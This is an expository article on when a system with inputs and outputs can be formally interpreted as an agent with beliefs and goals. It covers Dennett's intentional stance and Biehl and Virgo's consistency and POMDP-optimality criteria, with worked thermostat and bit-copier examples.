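# When a system with inputs and outputs can be interpreted as an agent: formal criteria for beliefs, goals and optimal action

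## The question and the mathematics it needs

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what agents are. An agent holds beliefs about the world, has goals, and chooses actions that serve those goals. A basic question in the field is when this description fits a system that receives inputs and produces outputs, such as a circuit, a computer program, a cell or an animal. Answering it means stating the exact conditions under which an observer may say that the system believes something, that it is pursuing a goal, and that its outputs are the best actions available given its beliefs. Several groups of researchers have proposed mathematical definitions, which disagree with one another.

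The usual small example is a household thermostat. An electrician will describe it as a circuit in which a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a contact, so that current starts the boiler. The householder may say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, believes that the room is colder than that, and so turns the heating on. The two accounts predict the same behaviour. But anyone who takes the cover off can see the parts the electrician describes, and will not find a belief or a desire among them. So either the householder is speaking loosely, or talk of beliefs and desires has some basis other than finding parts that correspond to them.

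### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) asked how a player might predict a chess computer's moves, and distinguished three strategies, which he called stances. From the physical stance, the player predicts the moves from the machine's present physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, the player ignores the physics, assumes that each part works as designed, and follows the program. From the intentional stance, the player works out the most rational move for something with the goals of chess and the computer's information about the board, and expects that move. Dennett thought that the best programs of his day were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a player who hoped to avoid defeat had to treat the machine much like a human opponent.

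Rationality here means only optimal design relative to a goal, under certain constraints and with certain information, some of which may be wrong. Dennett did not care whether one called the computer's information "beliefs" or something more guarded, because the calculation is the same either way. He also thought that no single stance was the correct one, since the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer and the physical stance when repairing it.

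He also noticed that ascribing beliefs and desires is circular, because behaviour is evidence of a belief only if one has already ascribed a desire, and vice versa. A thermostat that starts the boiler after a low reading might want warmth and believe that the boiler heats the room. It might also want cold, believe that the boiler cools the room, and take a low reading to mean that the room is hot. For living things, Dennett appealed to natural selection, which gives an observer a reason that behaviour alone does not provide to suppose that creatures want what keeps them alive and notice what helps them get it.

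Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) set out the strategy as a series of steps. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. As a working rule, Dennett proposed ascribing to the system belief in all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. He now made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense of the word.

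Dennett himself raised the worry that everything would be a believer if it were enough to find beliefs and desires that fit a system's behaviour. The lectern in his lecture room could be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Such an agent would stay put, as the lectern does. He replied that the intentional stance adds no predictive power here, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and computers, the stance often yields predictions that nobody can get in practice by another method.

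That reply raises a problem, because what is practical depends on who is predicting. An engineer who understands a thermostat's wiring can predict what it will do without attributing beliefs to it. Dennett borrowed from Robert Nozick the example of Martians so good at physics that they could compute human behaviour particle by particle, and so would have no more need to attribute beliefs to people than the engineer has to attribute them to a thermostat. Dennett held that people would still be believers. He argued that observers are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective matter, and Martians who never adopted it would miss a real pattern. For example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors by indefinitely many different movements of fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond to all of them in the same way.

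He also accepted that two rival interpretations of the same person might work about equally well. Far more interpretations fit a thermostat. Its control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were wired to other devices, so little in the mechanism itself makes its states about heat. Richer sensors and a wider range of actions reduce the number of interpretations that fit, though never, in principle, to a single one.

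Dennett gave no formal measure of how well a prediction must do, or of how to weigh an intentional prediction against a physical one. Most readers will agree that the lectern should not count as an intentional system, but they could not compute that judgement from his account.

### Treating a system as if it were an agent

People have long disputed whether a thermostat really is an agent. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, list the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig among those who count simple feedback devices as agents, and the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas among those who hold that a thermostat at most behaves like one. They see a similar dispute in current arguments about large language models. In papers from 2016 and 2017, Simon McGregor asked what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and took no position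 on whether a "true" agent must meet further conditions. A theory of the sense in which a thermostat behaves as though it had a goal is worth having even if the sceptics are right that it lacks something important.

Under McGregor's 2017 definition, a system is an as-if agent only relative to a formal theory of rationality, R, and the cognitive parameters, C, that R requires, such as beliefs and a goal. The system is an as-if agent with respect to the pair (R, C) if its effects on its environment are roughly the decisions that are rational under R for something with parameters C. The thermostat may be an as-if agent relative to a desire for warmth and a belief that boilers heat rooms, but not relative to a desire to save fuel above all else.

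McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, give a heuristic argument that goals have a place in physical descriptions. It is sometimes legitimate to predict an event from an assumption about a later one. For example, someone who knows that a room will be warm by evening can infer that the boiler will run in the afternoon. The later event then resembles what Aristotle called a final cause. McGregor and Chrisley argue that explanations of this type also need something that resembles a belief and can be mistaken.

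McGregor's definition leaves R unspecified. To specify it, one has to state what a system is, what a belief is, how beliefs should change, and which action is best. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, do this with standard tools from probability and decision theory. The same tools make the rival criteria easier to follow. Their paper also replaces Dennett's question about prediction with one about consistency. They ask whether, given full knowledge of how a system works inside, one can assign meanings to its physical states so that the states appear to carry out belief updating and decision making. They admit that full knowledge is a strong assumption.

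### Systems as tables of probabilities

The basic object is a Markov kernel, which is a table of conditional probabilities. Formally, it is a function that takes each element of a set $X$ to a probability distribution over a set $Y$. Biehl and Virgo write $PY$ for the set of distributions over $Y$ that give positive probability to only finitely many outcomes, a restriction that avoids some heavier mathematics. A kernel is then a function $\zeta: X \to PY$, and $\zeta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ given $x$.

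Suppose a room is either cold or warm at each time step, its heater is either on or off, and the room changes as follows.

| Room now | Heater | Probability of cold next | Probability of warm next |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | on | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| cold | off | 1 | 0 |
| warm | on | 0 | 1 |
| warm | off | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each row sums to 1, and the table is a kernel from (room, heater) pairs to room states. An ordinary function is the special case in which every row contains a single 1.

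The thermostat is a Moore machine, a system whose internal state changes with each input, possibly at random, and whose output depends only on the current state. Biehl and Virgo define the stochastic version using a set $M$ of internal states, a set $I$ of inputs, a set $O$ of outputs, a kernel $\mu: I \times M \to PM$ and a function $\omega: M \to O$. The kernel gives the probabilities of the next state from the current input and state, and the function determines the output from the current state. An input can therefore affect the output only by changing the internal state first.

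The thermostat's internal states are "idle" and "calling", its inputs are a low reading and a high reading, and its outputs are heater off and heater on. The output function sends idle to off and calling to on. With a working relay, a low reading always puts the machine into the calling state and a high reading always puts it into the idle state. With a worn relay, a low reading might move an idle machine to calling with probability 0.95 and leave it idle with probability 0.05, so that row of $\mu$ would contain these probabilities instead of 1 and 0.

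Biehl and Virgo chose Moore machines because these are general enough to represent the digital computers that control most artificial agents today, though they do not claim that every system is a Moore machine. A Moore machine describes a system's mechanism exactly, without referring to beliefs, and McGregor and colleagues associate this kind of description with Dennett's physical stance.

### Beliefs about something hidden

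For the householder's vocabulary one needs beliefs, and in this literature a belief is a probability distribution over a hidden state, meaning some variable that the system cannot observe directly. Suppose that the thermostat's sensor is imperfect. It gives a low reading with probability 0.9 when the room is cold and with probability 0.1 when the room is warm. Bayes' theorem gives the correct change of belief after a reading: multiply the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the reading under that possibility, then divide by the sum. If cold and warm start at 0.5 each, the probability of cold after a low reading is

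$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

That calculation treats the room as fixed. Real rooms change between readings, and the heater affects how they change. Bayesian filtering is the repeated use of Bayes' theorem on a hidden state that moves. At each step one carries the old belief forward through the transition table and then corrects it with the new reading. Biehl and Virgo combine the two operations in a single kernel $\kappa$, where $\kappa(h', s \mid h, a)$ is the probability that hidden state $h$ under action $a$ leads to the next hidden state $h'$ together with the observation $s$. From a warm room with the heater off, for example, the probability of a cold room and a low reading is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If $b(h)$ is the current probability of $h$, then the belief after action $a$ and observation $s$ is

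$$b'(h') = f(b, a, s)(h') = \frac{\sum_{h} \kappa(h', s \mid h, a)\, b(h)}{\sum_{\bar h, \bar h'} \kappa(\bar h', s \mid \bar h, a)\, b(\bar h)}.$$

The numerator adds up the probabilities of every way of arriving at $h'$ while observing $s$, and the denominator is the total probability of observing $s$. Suppose the probability of cold is again 0.5, the heater is off and the reading is low. The ways of ending up cold add to 0.54 and the ways of ending up warm add to 0.04, so the new probability of cold is 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. If the heater is on instead, the totals are 0.09 for cold and 0.09 for warm, and the probability of cold stays at 0.5, because the low reading is as likely to come from a sensor error as from a room that failed to warm up. Ascribing correctly updated beliefs to a thermostat therefore requires keeping track of its actions as well as its sensor readings.

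Bayes' theorem does not apply when the denominator is zero, which means that the observation was impossible according to the model. For example, if the sensor never erred, a low reading would be impossible in a room that was certainly warm with the heater on. We then need a convention for what happens to the belief. One option Biehl and Virgo suggest is to leave it unchanged.

### Rewards and the best action

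A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a goal. It consists of a set $H$ of hidden states, a set $A$ of actions, a set $S$ of observations, the kernel $\kappa$, and a reward function $r$ that gives a number $r(h, a)$ for taking action $a$ in hidden state $h$. For example, the reward at each step could be 1 if the room is warm and 0 if it is cold, minus 0.25 if the heater is on. A thermostat doesn't receive these numbers. When an observer uses a POMDP to interpret a machine, the rewards and hidden states are part of the interpretation and need not exist physically.

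The goal is to collect as much reward as possible, on average, over an unlimited future. Since an unlimited sum can be infinite, later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r(h_t, a_t)\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected value. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.5 at the next step and 0.25 at the step after that, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 2. (One could fix a last step instead of discounting; Biehl and Virgo deal only with the discounted case.)

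A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy can depend on the current belief alone, because a correctly updated belief contains everything in the record of past readings and actions that is relevant to the future. One can therefore treat the belief, called the belief state in this context, as the state of a new decision problem in which nothing is hidden, and look for a policy that assigns an action to each belief state.

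The value of a belief state, $V^*(b)$, is the largest expected discounted reward that any policy can obtain from it. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(b) = \max_{a \in A}\left(\sum_{h} b(h)\, r(h,a) + \gamma \sum_{s,h,h'} \kappa(h', s \mid h, a)\, b(h)\, V^*(f(b,a,s))\right).$$

The sum on the left is the expected immediate reward. The sum on the right averages the value of the next belief over the possible next observations, weighted by their probabilities. The filtering formula above gives the next belief for each observation. The optimal policy $\pi^*(b)$ is to take whichever action attains the maximum.

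With a noisy sensor even the heater problem is awkward to solve by hand. With a perfect sensor it is easy, since after one step the belief is always a certainty one way or the other. Guess that the best plan is to heat a cold room and to leave the heater off in a warm one. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the two values then satisfy

$$V(\text{warm}) = 1 + 0.5\,(0.8\,V(\text{warm}) + 0.2\,V(\text{cold})),$$
$$V(\text{cold}) = -0.25 + 0.5\,(0.8\,V(\text{warm}) + 0.2\,V(\text{cold})),$$

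and the solution is 1.75 for warm and 0.5 for cold. To test the guess, depart from the plan for a single step. Heating a warm room is worth 1.625, which is less than 1.75. Leaving the heater off in a cold room is worth 0.25, which is less than 0.5. The guess was right.

If the starting belief is uncertain, with probability $p$ that the room is cold, heating is worth $1.625 - 1.125p$ and not heating is worth $1.75 - 1.5p$. The optimal policy is therefore to heat when $p$ is above $1/3$ and not to heat when it is below, with either action optimal at exactly $1/3$. At $p = 0.5$, heating has a lower expected immediate reward than not heating (0.25 against 0.5) but a higher total value (1.0625 against 1), because the room is likely to be warm afterwards.

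A thermostat with a working relay and a perfect sensor follows this policy exactly. It turns the heater on after a low reading, when the room is certainly cold, and off after a high reading, when the room is certainly warm. The householder was therefore right in a precise sense. But the thermostat's behaviour does not determine its beliefs and goals, so the calculation also gives a numerical example of Dennett's circle of belief and desire. Any heating cost between 1/9 and 2/3 leads to the same choices once the temperature is certain, so an observer cannot tell from those choices which cost to write into the reward function. Swapping the words "cold" and "warm" throughout the tables also leaves every result unchanged. Under that interpretation, the thermostat wants the room cold, believes the boiler cools it and reads its sensor backwards, yet still acts optimally.

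### Five proposals

There are at least five proposals about when a description of this kind is legitimate.

- Biehl and Virgo look inside the system: a function called an interpretation map assigns a belief to each internal state, these beliefs must change as Bayes' theorem requires, and every output must be the optimal action for the current belief.
- McGregor and colleagues use only a system's input-output behaviour, which they represent by an object called a transducer, and permit any combination of imagined environment and goal for which that behaviour is optimal.
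- A criterion based on success begins with a real environment in which the system does well, and derives its beliefs from that success.
- A criterion based on predictive advantage, the closest of the five to Dennett, accepts an agent description only where it accounts for the behaviour better than a mechanical one.
- A criterion based on adaptation counts a system as an agent if it would behave differently, in a way that suits its goal, were its actions to have different effects.

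Depending on the proposal, an investigator would need to know the system's wiring, its full range of behaviour, its surroundings, a rival explanation, or what would happen in altered surroundings. The proposals also disagree about whether Dennett's lectern counts as an agent, since some of them admit every system, even if only under a description that nobody would find useful. They differ in how many combinations of belief and goal they allow for a single system, and in how they treat systems that reason or choose imperfectly, as all animals do. Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian updating, while McGregor and colleagues can also judge a system optimal within a restricted class, such as systems without memory.

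## Reading internal states as beliefs

The half of Biehl and Virgo's criterion that deals with beliefs comes from an earlier paper, *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021). In that paper, an observer may say that a physical system is drawing inferences from its inputs, rather than merely reacting to them, when the beliefs attached to its internal states change according to Bayes' theorem. This requirement doesn't involve goals or actions, so both a memory chip and an animal could qualify.

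The system is a Moore machine without outputs, consisting of internal states $M$, inputs $I$ and the kernel $\mu$. The observer supplies everything else needed to read the internal states as beliefs.

### What the observer supplies

An interpretation has these parts:

- a set $H$ of hidden states, which the attributed beliefs are about;
- an interpretation map $\psi: M \to PH$, where $\psi(h \mid m)$ is the probability that the attributed belief gives to $h$ when the machine is in state $m$;
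- a model kernel $\kappa$, which gives the probability of each next hidden state together with the next input to the machine;
- for a system that acts, a set $A$ of actions and an action function $\alpha: M \to A$.

The interpretation map works as a lookup table from machine states to beliefs. It has the mathematical form of a Markov kernel, but nobody samples hidden states from it. Virgo and colleagues call a machine together with a chosen interpretation a reasoner.

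Biehl and Virgo added actions in 2022. Their model kernel is $\kappa: H \times A \to P(H \times I)$, the same kind of table as in a POMDP, with the machine's input as the observation. If $A$ has only one element, their definition reduces to the 2021 one.

### The consistency equation

Most choices of $\psi$ and $\kappa$ will not fit a given machine. To write down the condition, let $p(h', i \mid m)$ stand for the probability, according to the belief attached to $m$, that the next hidden state is $h'$ and the next input is $i$. Let $p(i \mid m)$ be the probability of the input alone:

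$$p(h', i \mid m) = \sum_{h} \kappa(h', i \mid h, \alpha(m))\, \psi(h \mid m), \qquad p(i \mid m) = \sum_{h'} p(h', i \mid m).$$

The interpretation is consistent if, for every state $m$, input $i$, next state $m'$ and hidden state $h'$,

$$p(h', i \mid m)\, \mu(m' \mid i, m) = \psi(h' \mid m')\, p(i \mid m)\, \mu(m' \mid i, m).$$

This looks less like Bayes' theorem than it is. If the machine can never go from $m$ to $m'$ on input $i$, then $\mu(m' \mid i, m)$ is zero, both sides vanish, and the equation requires nothing. If it can, we may divide both sides by $\mu(m' \mid i, m)$. If the input also has positive probability under the attributed belief, we may divide by $p(i \mid m)$ too, which leaves

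$$\psi(h' \mid m') = \frac{p(h', i \mid m)}{p(i \mid m)}.$$

The right-hand side is the Bayesian filtering formula, with $\psi(m)$ as the old belief, $\alpha(m)$ as the action and $i$ as the observation. The belief attached to the machine's next state must equal the posterior.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues describe the same condition by comparing two ways to find the machine's updated belief. An observer can read off the belief attached to the present state and update it by Bayes' theorem, or let the machine take its step and read off the belief attached to the new state. The two results must match. Virgo and colleagues trace the core idea to Rudolf Kalman's 1960 work on filtering, though Kalman was designing filters, whereas here the machine already exists and the observer is looking for a model that its states could be about.

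### A machine that copies a bit

One example is a machine that stores its last input. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two inputs, 0 and 1. Input 0 puts it in state 0 and input 1 puts it in state 1, whatever state it was in before. It takes no actions.

An observer might model the world as a hidden bit and an imperfect sensor. At each step a fair coin toss sets the bit, and the sensor then gives an input that matches the new bit with probability 0.9. So $\kappa(h', i \mid h)$ is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 when the input matches the new bit and 0.05 when it does not, whatever the old bit $h$ was. The observer assigns each internal state the belief that the hidden bit equals that state with probability 0.9.

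Suppose the machine is in state 0 and receives input 1. The probability that the new bit and the input are both 1 is 0.45, and the total probability of input 1 is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, so the posterior probability that the bit is 1 is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The machine moves to state 1, and the belief attached to that state also gives a probability of 0.9 that the bit is 1, as the equation requires. Starting from state 1 would change none of these numbers, because the coin toss has replaced the old bit. Input 0 gives the same calculation with the labels swapped. These cases cover every combination of state and input, so the interpretation is consistent.

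Under this model, 0.9 is the only consistent probability. But an observer who assumes the sensor is right 70% of the time can use 0.7 instead, and one who assumes it is right only 10% of the time can read state 1 as the belief that the bit is probably 0. If the observer assumes 50%, the readings carry no information and both states represent the same belief. Each interpretation is consistent with its own assumption, because the machine only copies its input and the observer chooses what accuracy to assume for the sensor.

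### Two machines that fail

If a machine with only one state replaces the copier and the model with the 90% sensor stays the same, no interpretation map can satisfy the equation. The attached belief must give the bit a probability of 0.9 of being 1 after input 1, and 0.1 after input 0. But the machine is in the same state after either input, and the map attaches only one belief to each state.

The observer can still find a consistent interpretation of the one-state machine by changing the model, for instance to one with a useless sensor or one whose hidden variable has only one possible value. Virgo and colleagues note that every machine has an interpretation of the second kind. The consistency equation can therefore rule out a particular pairing of machine and model, but never a machine altogether.

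A less obvious failure is a copier that stores the wrong bit 20% of the time. On input 1 it goes to state 1 with probability 0.8 and to state 0 with probability 0.2. The equation applies to every possible move, so both states must be assigned the posterior for input 1, a probability of 0.9 that the bit is 1. Both moves are also possible on input 0, so the same two states must be assigned a probability of 0.1, which is a contradiction because each state can have only one posterior.

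The noisy copier fails the consistency equation even though its memory holds information about the hidden bit. An engineer who sees only a 1 stored there should conclude that the hidden bit is 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. But the equation requires the probability given the input the system received, which is 0.9 after input 1, so a system that received a 1 and ended up at 0.74 has not updated by Bayes' theorem.

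The interpretation of the same hardware depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. If the storage fault counts as part of the sensor, the input is the bit that reaches the memory. The machine then copies its input perfectly, and 0.74 is a consistent belief under a model in which the sensor is 74% accurate.

Virgo and colleagues show that, for machines with finitely many states and inputs, consistency depends only on which states the machine can reach from each state on each input, not on how probable those moves are, so the size of the error doesn't matter. If every state can follow every state on every input, then all states must carry the same belief. This is because the belief attached to the present state, whatever it is, gives some input a positive probability. Every state can follow on that input, so every state must carry the resulting posterior.

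Virgo and colleagues call this a fairly strong constraint on a machine's dynamics. It is severe for physical devices, because real memory has a small chance of corrupting what it stores. If a fault can turn any state into any other, even a fault rate of one in a billion leaves the device with no informative beliefs under the exact definition. An observer has to either treat the device as fault-free or accept approximate updating, which this definition does not cover.

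### Inputs that the model rules out

The derivation of Bayes' theorem required $p(i \mid m)$ to be positive. Virgo and colleagues call an input subjectively possible in a state if the belief attached to that state gives it a positive probability, and subjectively impossible otherwise. A subjectively impossible input may well still occur in the real world.

If a machine in state $m$ receives an input $i$ that its belief rules out, $p(i \mid m)$ is zero, and so is $p(h', i \mid m)$ for every $h'$. Both sides of the consistency equation are then zero whatever belief is attached to the next state, so the equation allows the machine to move to any state. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that many different posteriors likewise satisfy Bayes' theorem in this case. Virgo and colleagues compare this to logic, where any statement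 follows from a contradiction.

The first example is a machine with three states and two inputs. In the model, a hidden variable takes one of two fixed values, and the input reveals that value without error. The machine's first state is interpreted as an even belief between the two values, and each of the other states as certainty about one of them. From the first state, either input moves the machine to the matching certain state, and repeating that input keeps it there. If the opposite input then arrives, the machine moves to a random state. The interpretation is still consistent because a belief that is certain of one value assigns zero probability to the opposite input, and consistency does not constrain how the machine responds to inputs with zero probability.

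The same freedom can make an interpretation trivial. Suppose an observer of the perfect bit copier adopts a model in which a coin toss sets the hidden bit at every step but the input is always 0. The machine enters state 1 only on input 1, which this model excludes, so the observer can attach any belief to state 1 and still satisfy the equation.

Virgo and colleagues describe their rule as the minimal assumption and mention stricter alternatives, such as leaving some states without any belief or requiring the posterior to be meaningful even after an impossible input. They suspect that the stricter conditions could yield interesting results, but do not pursue them.

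### Fixed and changing hidden variables

The hidden bit in the copier's model changes at every step, so updating beliefs about it is Bayesian filtering. Virgo and colleagues use "Bayesian inference" for the special case in which the hidden variable never changes and the inputs are independent samples whose probabilities depend on it.

A machine that passes when the hidden variable changes can fail when the variable is fixed. Suppose the hidden bit never changes and the 90% sensor reports it repeatedly. If the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.9 after one reading of 1, a second reading of 1 should raise it to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988. But the copier is in state 1 after each reading, so the belief attached to that state cannot rise. A repeated reading leaves only certainties unchanged, and a contrary reading cannot shift them either, so both of the copier's states would have to carry the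 same certainty.

To accumulate evidence, a machine has to count. The third example in the 2021 paper is a machine with inputs +1 and −1 whose state $k$ is the running total. In the model, somebody has picked one of two biased coins. One gives +1 with probability 0.75, the other with probability 0.25. Each +1 triples the odds in favour of the first coin and each −1 divides them by three, so a consistent belief is

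$$\psi(\text{first coin} \mid k) = \frac{3^k}{3^k + 1}.$$

The paper's appendix prints this formula upside down and wrongly normalised, but the corrected version satisfies the equation. The probability is 0.5 at $k = 0$ and 0.9 at $k = 2$. Odds of 5 to 1 at $k = 0$ would also be consistent, provided they tripled and shrank in the same way. The mechanism constrains how the beliefs change, but the observer can choose the initial beliefs.

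In the paper's second example, the system keeps two counts, $i$ for the +1 inputs and $j$ for the −1 inputs, both starting at 1. The hidden variable is the bias $h$ of a single coin, which is the probability of +1 and can be any number between 0 and 1. The belief attached to state $(i, j)$ is a Beta distribution with density proportional to $h^{i-1}(1-h)^{j-1}$. In state (1, 1), all biases are equally likely. After three +1 inputs and one −1 input, the state is (4, 2) and the expected probability of +1 is 4/6, or about 0.67.

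The counter adds 1 to one of two numbers, without multiplying or dividing any probabilities, and the interpretation map turns the numbers into the correct posterior. Statisticians have long used the same shortcut, known as conjugate priors. They start with a model and look for a family of distributions that contains both the prior and every posterior, so that they only have to update the parameters that pick out a member of the family. Virgo and colleagues work in the other direction, starting with the machine and asking which model would let its states serve as these parameters.

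### Many states, one belief

The state of the machine with two counts also determines the difference between them, so the two-coin interpretation applies to this machine too. The observer maps the state $(i, j)$ to $i - j$ and then attaches the belief for that difference. The states (5, 3) and (12, 10) both have a difference of 2, so both carry a probability of 0.9 for the first coin. The same machine can therefore be consistently interpreted either as estimating an unknown bias or as deciding between two known ones.

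The two-coin map sends many machine states to a single belief. Biehl and Virgo allow this in general, and observe that an interpretation therefore coarse-grains the system, grouping states together and ignoring the differences within each group. If two states carry the same belief and have the same action, then any input the belief allows takes them to states that also share a belief. An observer can follow the beliefs without knowing which state in a group the machine is in.

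Coarse-graining also allows a machine to move at random among states that carry the same belief, because they all satisfy the equation equally well. In a memory chip, for example, a stored 1 corresponds to a huge number of arrangements of electrons, and the interpretation still holds as long as movement among these never turns a 1 into a 0. In their 2025 paper on regulators, Virgo and colleagues say that such interpretations probably suit the large-scale "software" level of a system better than its microscopic parts.

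### Beliefs of a system that acts

The household thermostat is a system that acts. If its relay works, it calls for heat after every low reading and is idle after every high one. If the sensor in the earlier model of the room is perfect, the observer can interpret the calling state as certainty that the room is cold and the idle state as certainty that it is warm. This interpretation is consistent because each reading shows whether the room is cold or warm and moves the thermostat to the matching state.

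With a 90% sensor, no interpretation map works. Let $q$ be the probability of a cold room that the observer attaches to the calling state. A calling thermostat that receives another low reading stays in the calling state, so a step of heating followed by a low reading must leave $q$ unchanged. The filtering formula gives

$$q = \frac{0.18\,q}{0.1 + 0.16\,q},$$

which holds only if $q$ is 0 or 0.5. But an idle thermostat that receives a low reading also moves to the calling state, and in that case the posterior probability of a cold room is at least 0.69, whatever belief the idle state carried. The calling state would need two different beliefs. To keep correct beliefs about this room, the thermostat would have to remember more than its last reading.

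Biehl and Virgo allow a machine with no outputs to be interpreted as taking actions that influence the hidden state. These actions exist only within the interpretation, but the beliefs attributed to the machine can still change consistently with them. Biehl and Virgo require the attributed actions to match the machine's outputs only when they add a goal to the interpretation.

### Consistent beliefs can be false

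The consistency equation contains only the machine's own transitions and the parts that the observer supplied, not the real environment, so hidden states need no physical counterpart. For example, if somebody presses the bit copier's two input keys at whim, there is no hidden bit, coin toss or faulty sensor. The interpretation with the 90% sensor is still consistent, because it depends only on the copier copying its input.

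Virgo and colleagues chose this deliberately. A reasoner's beliefs can be consistent but wrong, and inferences that are sound in one environment may fail when the system is in another. For example, if the running-total machine's inputs alternate between +1 and −1 for ever, the probability assigned to the first coin will keep swinging between 0.75 and 0.5. A person would soon notice the pattern, but the two-coin model treats the inputs as independent tosses, so it contains no hypothesis under which they alternate.

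*Information mechanics* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about Bayesian updating in general. Updating by Bayes' theorem under an assumed model guarantees internal coherence, but it does not guarantee that a system infers the state of its environment faithfully. A system's internal dynamics also cannot create information about hidden causes beyond what its inputs carried.

The free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, also treats a system's internal states as standing for beliefs about what lies outside it. The versions that Virgo and colleagues discuss derive the model from the actual joint behaviour of system and environment, and assume that this behaviour has settled into a statistically steady pattern. The 2021 definition doesn't need this assumption, because the observer chooses the model independently of that behaviour, but it also offers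 no way to rank a true model above a false one. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the model closest to the real environment could count as the best, and that a designer's intention or an evolutionary history might also favour one interpretation, though all of these facts lie outside the machine.

In principle, an experimenter can still test whether a particular interpretation is consistent by measuring which states follow which inputs. If the copier even once stores a 0 after an input of 1, the interpretation with the 90% sensor does not fit it.

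## Adding a goal and optimal action

An observer can attribute consistent beliefs about a hidden bit to the bit copier even if the copier does not use them. To describe it as an agent, the observer must also name a goal and show that the copier's outputs serve it. Definition 5, the main definition in Biehl and Virgo's 2022 paper, adds this requirement to the consistency equation.

### The full criterion

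The definition applies to a Moore machine with states $M$, inputs $I$, outputs $O$, kernel $\mu$ and output function $\omega$. The observer proposes a POMDP and an interpretation map $\psi: M \to PH$, where $H$ is the POMDP's set of hidden states. The POMDP's actions must be the machine's outputs, and its observations must be the machine's inputs. The observer is free to choose everything else: the hidden states, the model kernel $\kappa$, the reward function $r$ and the discount factor $\gamma$. The machine has a consistent interpretation as a solution to the POMDP if two conditions hold:

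1. The attributed beliefs satisfy the consistency equation, with the machine's real output $\omega(m)$ as the action in each state $m$.
2. In every state, the output is the optimal action for the attributed belief: $\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$.

The second condition makes an interpretation harder to check, because $\pi^*$ comes from the Bellman equation. An investigator has to solve the whole decision problem before looking up the best action for each state's belief.

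Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with such an interpretation. Whether the thermostat is an agent therefore depends on the POMDP and interpretation map supplied. With a working relay and a perfect sensor, it qualifies as an agent for the heater problem with a heating cost of 0.25. If the observer raises the heating cost to 1, its beliefs remain consistent, but the best policy is never to heat, so the output of the calling state is wrong. With the 90% sensor, the thermostat fails the first condition for this room, whatever the reward.

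### Copying a bit for a reward

The bit copier shows that a system can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. The model with the 90% sensor and the beliefs that went with it stay the same, but the copier now outputs its state. The reward is 1 if the output equals the hidden bit and 0 otherwise.

Copying gives an average reward of 0.9 per step, and outputting the opposite bit gives 0.1. The output doesn't affect later coin tosses or inputs, so expected future reward is the same for either bit, and the optimal action is the one with the higher immediate reward, which is copying. With a discount factor of 0.9, copying forever has an expected total discounted reward of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, and the copier meets both conditions.

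An inverter has the same states and transitions as the copier but outputs the opposite bit. It also has the same beliefs, since the model kernel does not depend on the action. It receives a reward of 0.1 per step, for a total of 1, and fails only the second condition. An observer can still interpret the inverter as an agent by rewarding mismatches instead, or by assuming that the sensor is right only 10% of the time.

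If the reward for matching is held fixed, the second condition also restricts which beliefs an observer can attribute to the copier. The observer can assume any sensor accuracy above one half, because the last bit received is then the better guess. Accuracies below one half also gave consistent beliefs, but under those beliefs the copier should output the opposite bit.

At exactly one half, both states carry the same even belief, and either output is optimal. The copier outputs 0 in one state and 1 in the other, but $\pi^*$ is a function that gives one action for each belief, so this interpretation fails a strict reading of Definition 5. It would pass if the second condition required only that each output be one of the best actions.

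### Why checking one state at a time is enough

The second condition compares each output with a belief but does not constrain what the machine does next. A claim about long-run reward also depends on how the belief changes. In the Bellman equation, an action's value depends partly on its consequences, which are calculated assuming that the next belief will be $f(b,a,s)$, the result of Bayesian filtering. If the machine moved to a state with some other belief, its later outputs would suit that belief, and the calculation behind its first output would no longer hold.

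Biehl and Virgo's Proposition 1 rules this out. Suppose the machine is in state $m$, the attributed belief gives input $i$ a positive probability, and the machine can move to $m'$ on that input. Then, for every hidden state $h'$,

$$\psi(h' \mid m') = f(\psi(m), \pi^*(\psi(m)), i)(h').$$

The proof is a substitution. Take the consistency equation with $\omega(m)$ as the action. The move and the input both have positive probability, so dividing by those probabilities leaves the filtering formula, as it did for beliefs alone:

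$$\psi(h' \mid m') = f(\psi(m), \omega(m), i)(h').$$

By the second condition, $\omega(m)$ equals $\pi^*(\psi(m))$. Replacing one by the other gives the proposition.

The machine's beliefs therefore change exactly as the Bellman equation assumes. If the machine's transitions are random, this holds for every state it might enter. An input with probability zero under the machine's current belief may send it to any state, but cannot affect the expected reward.

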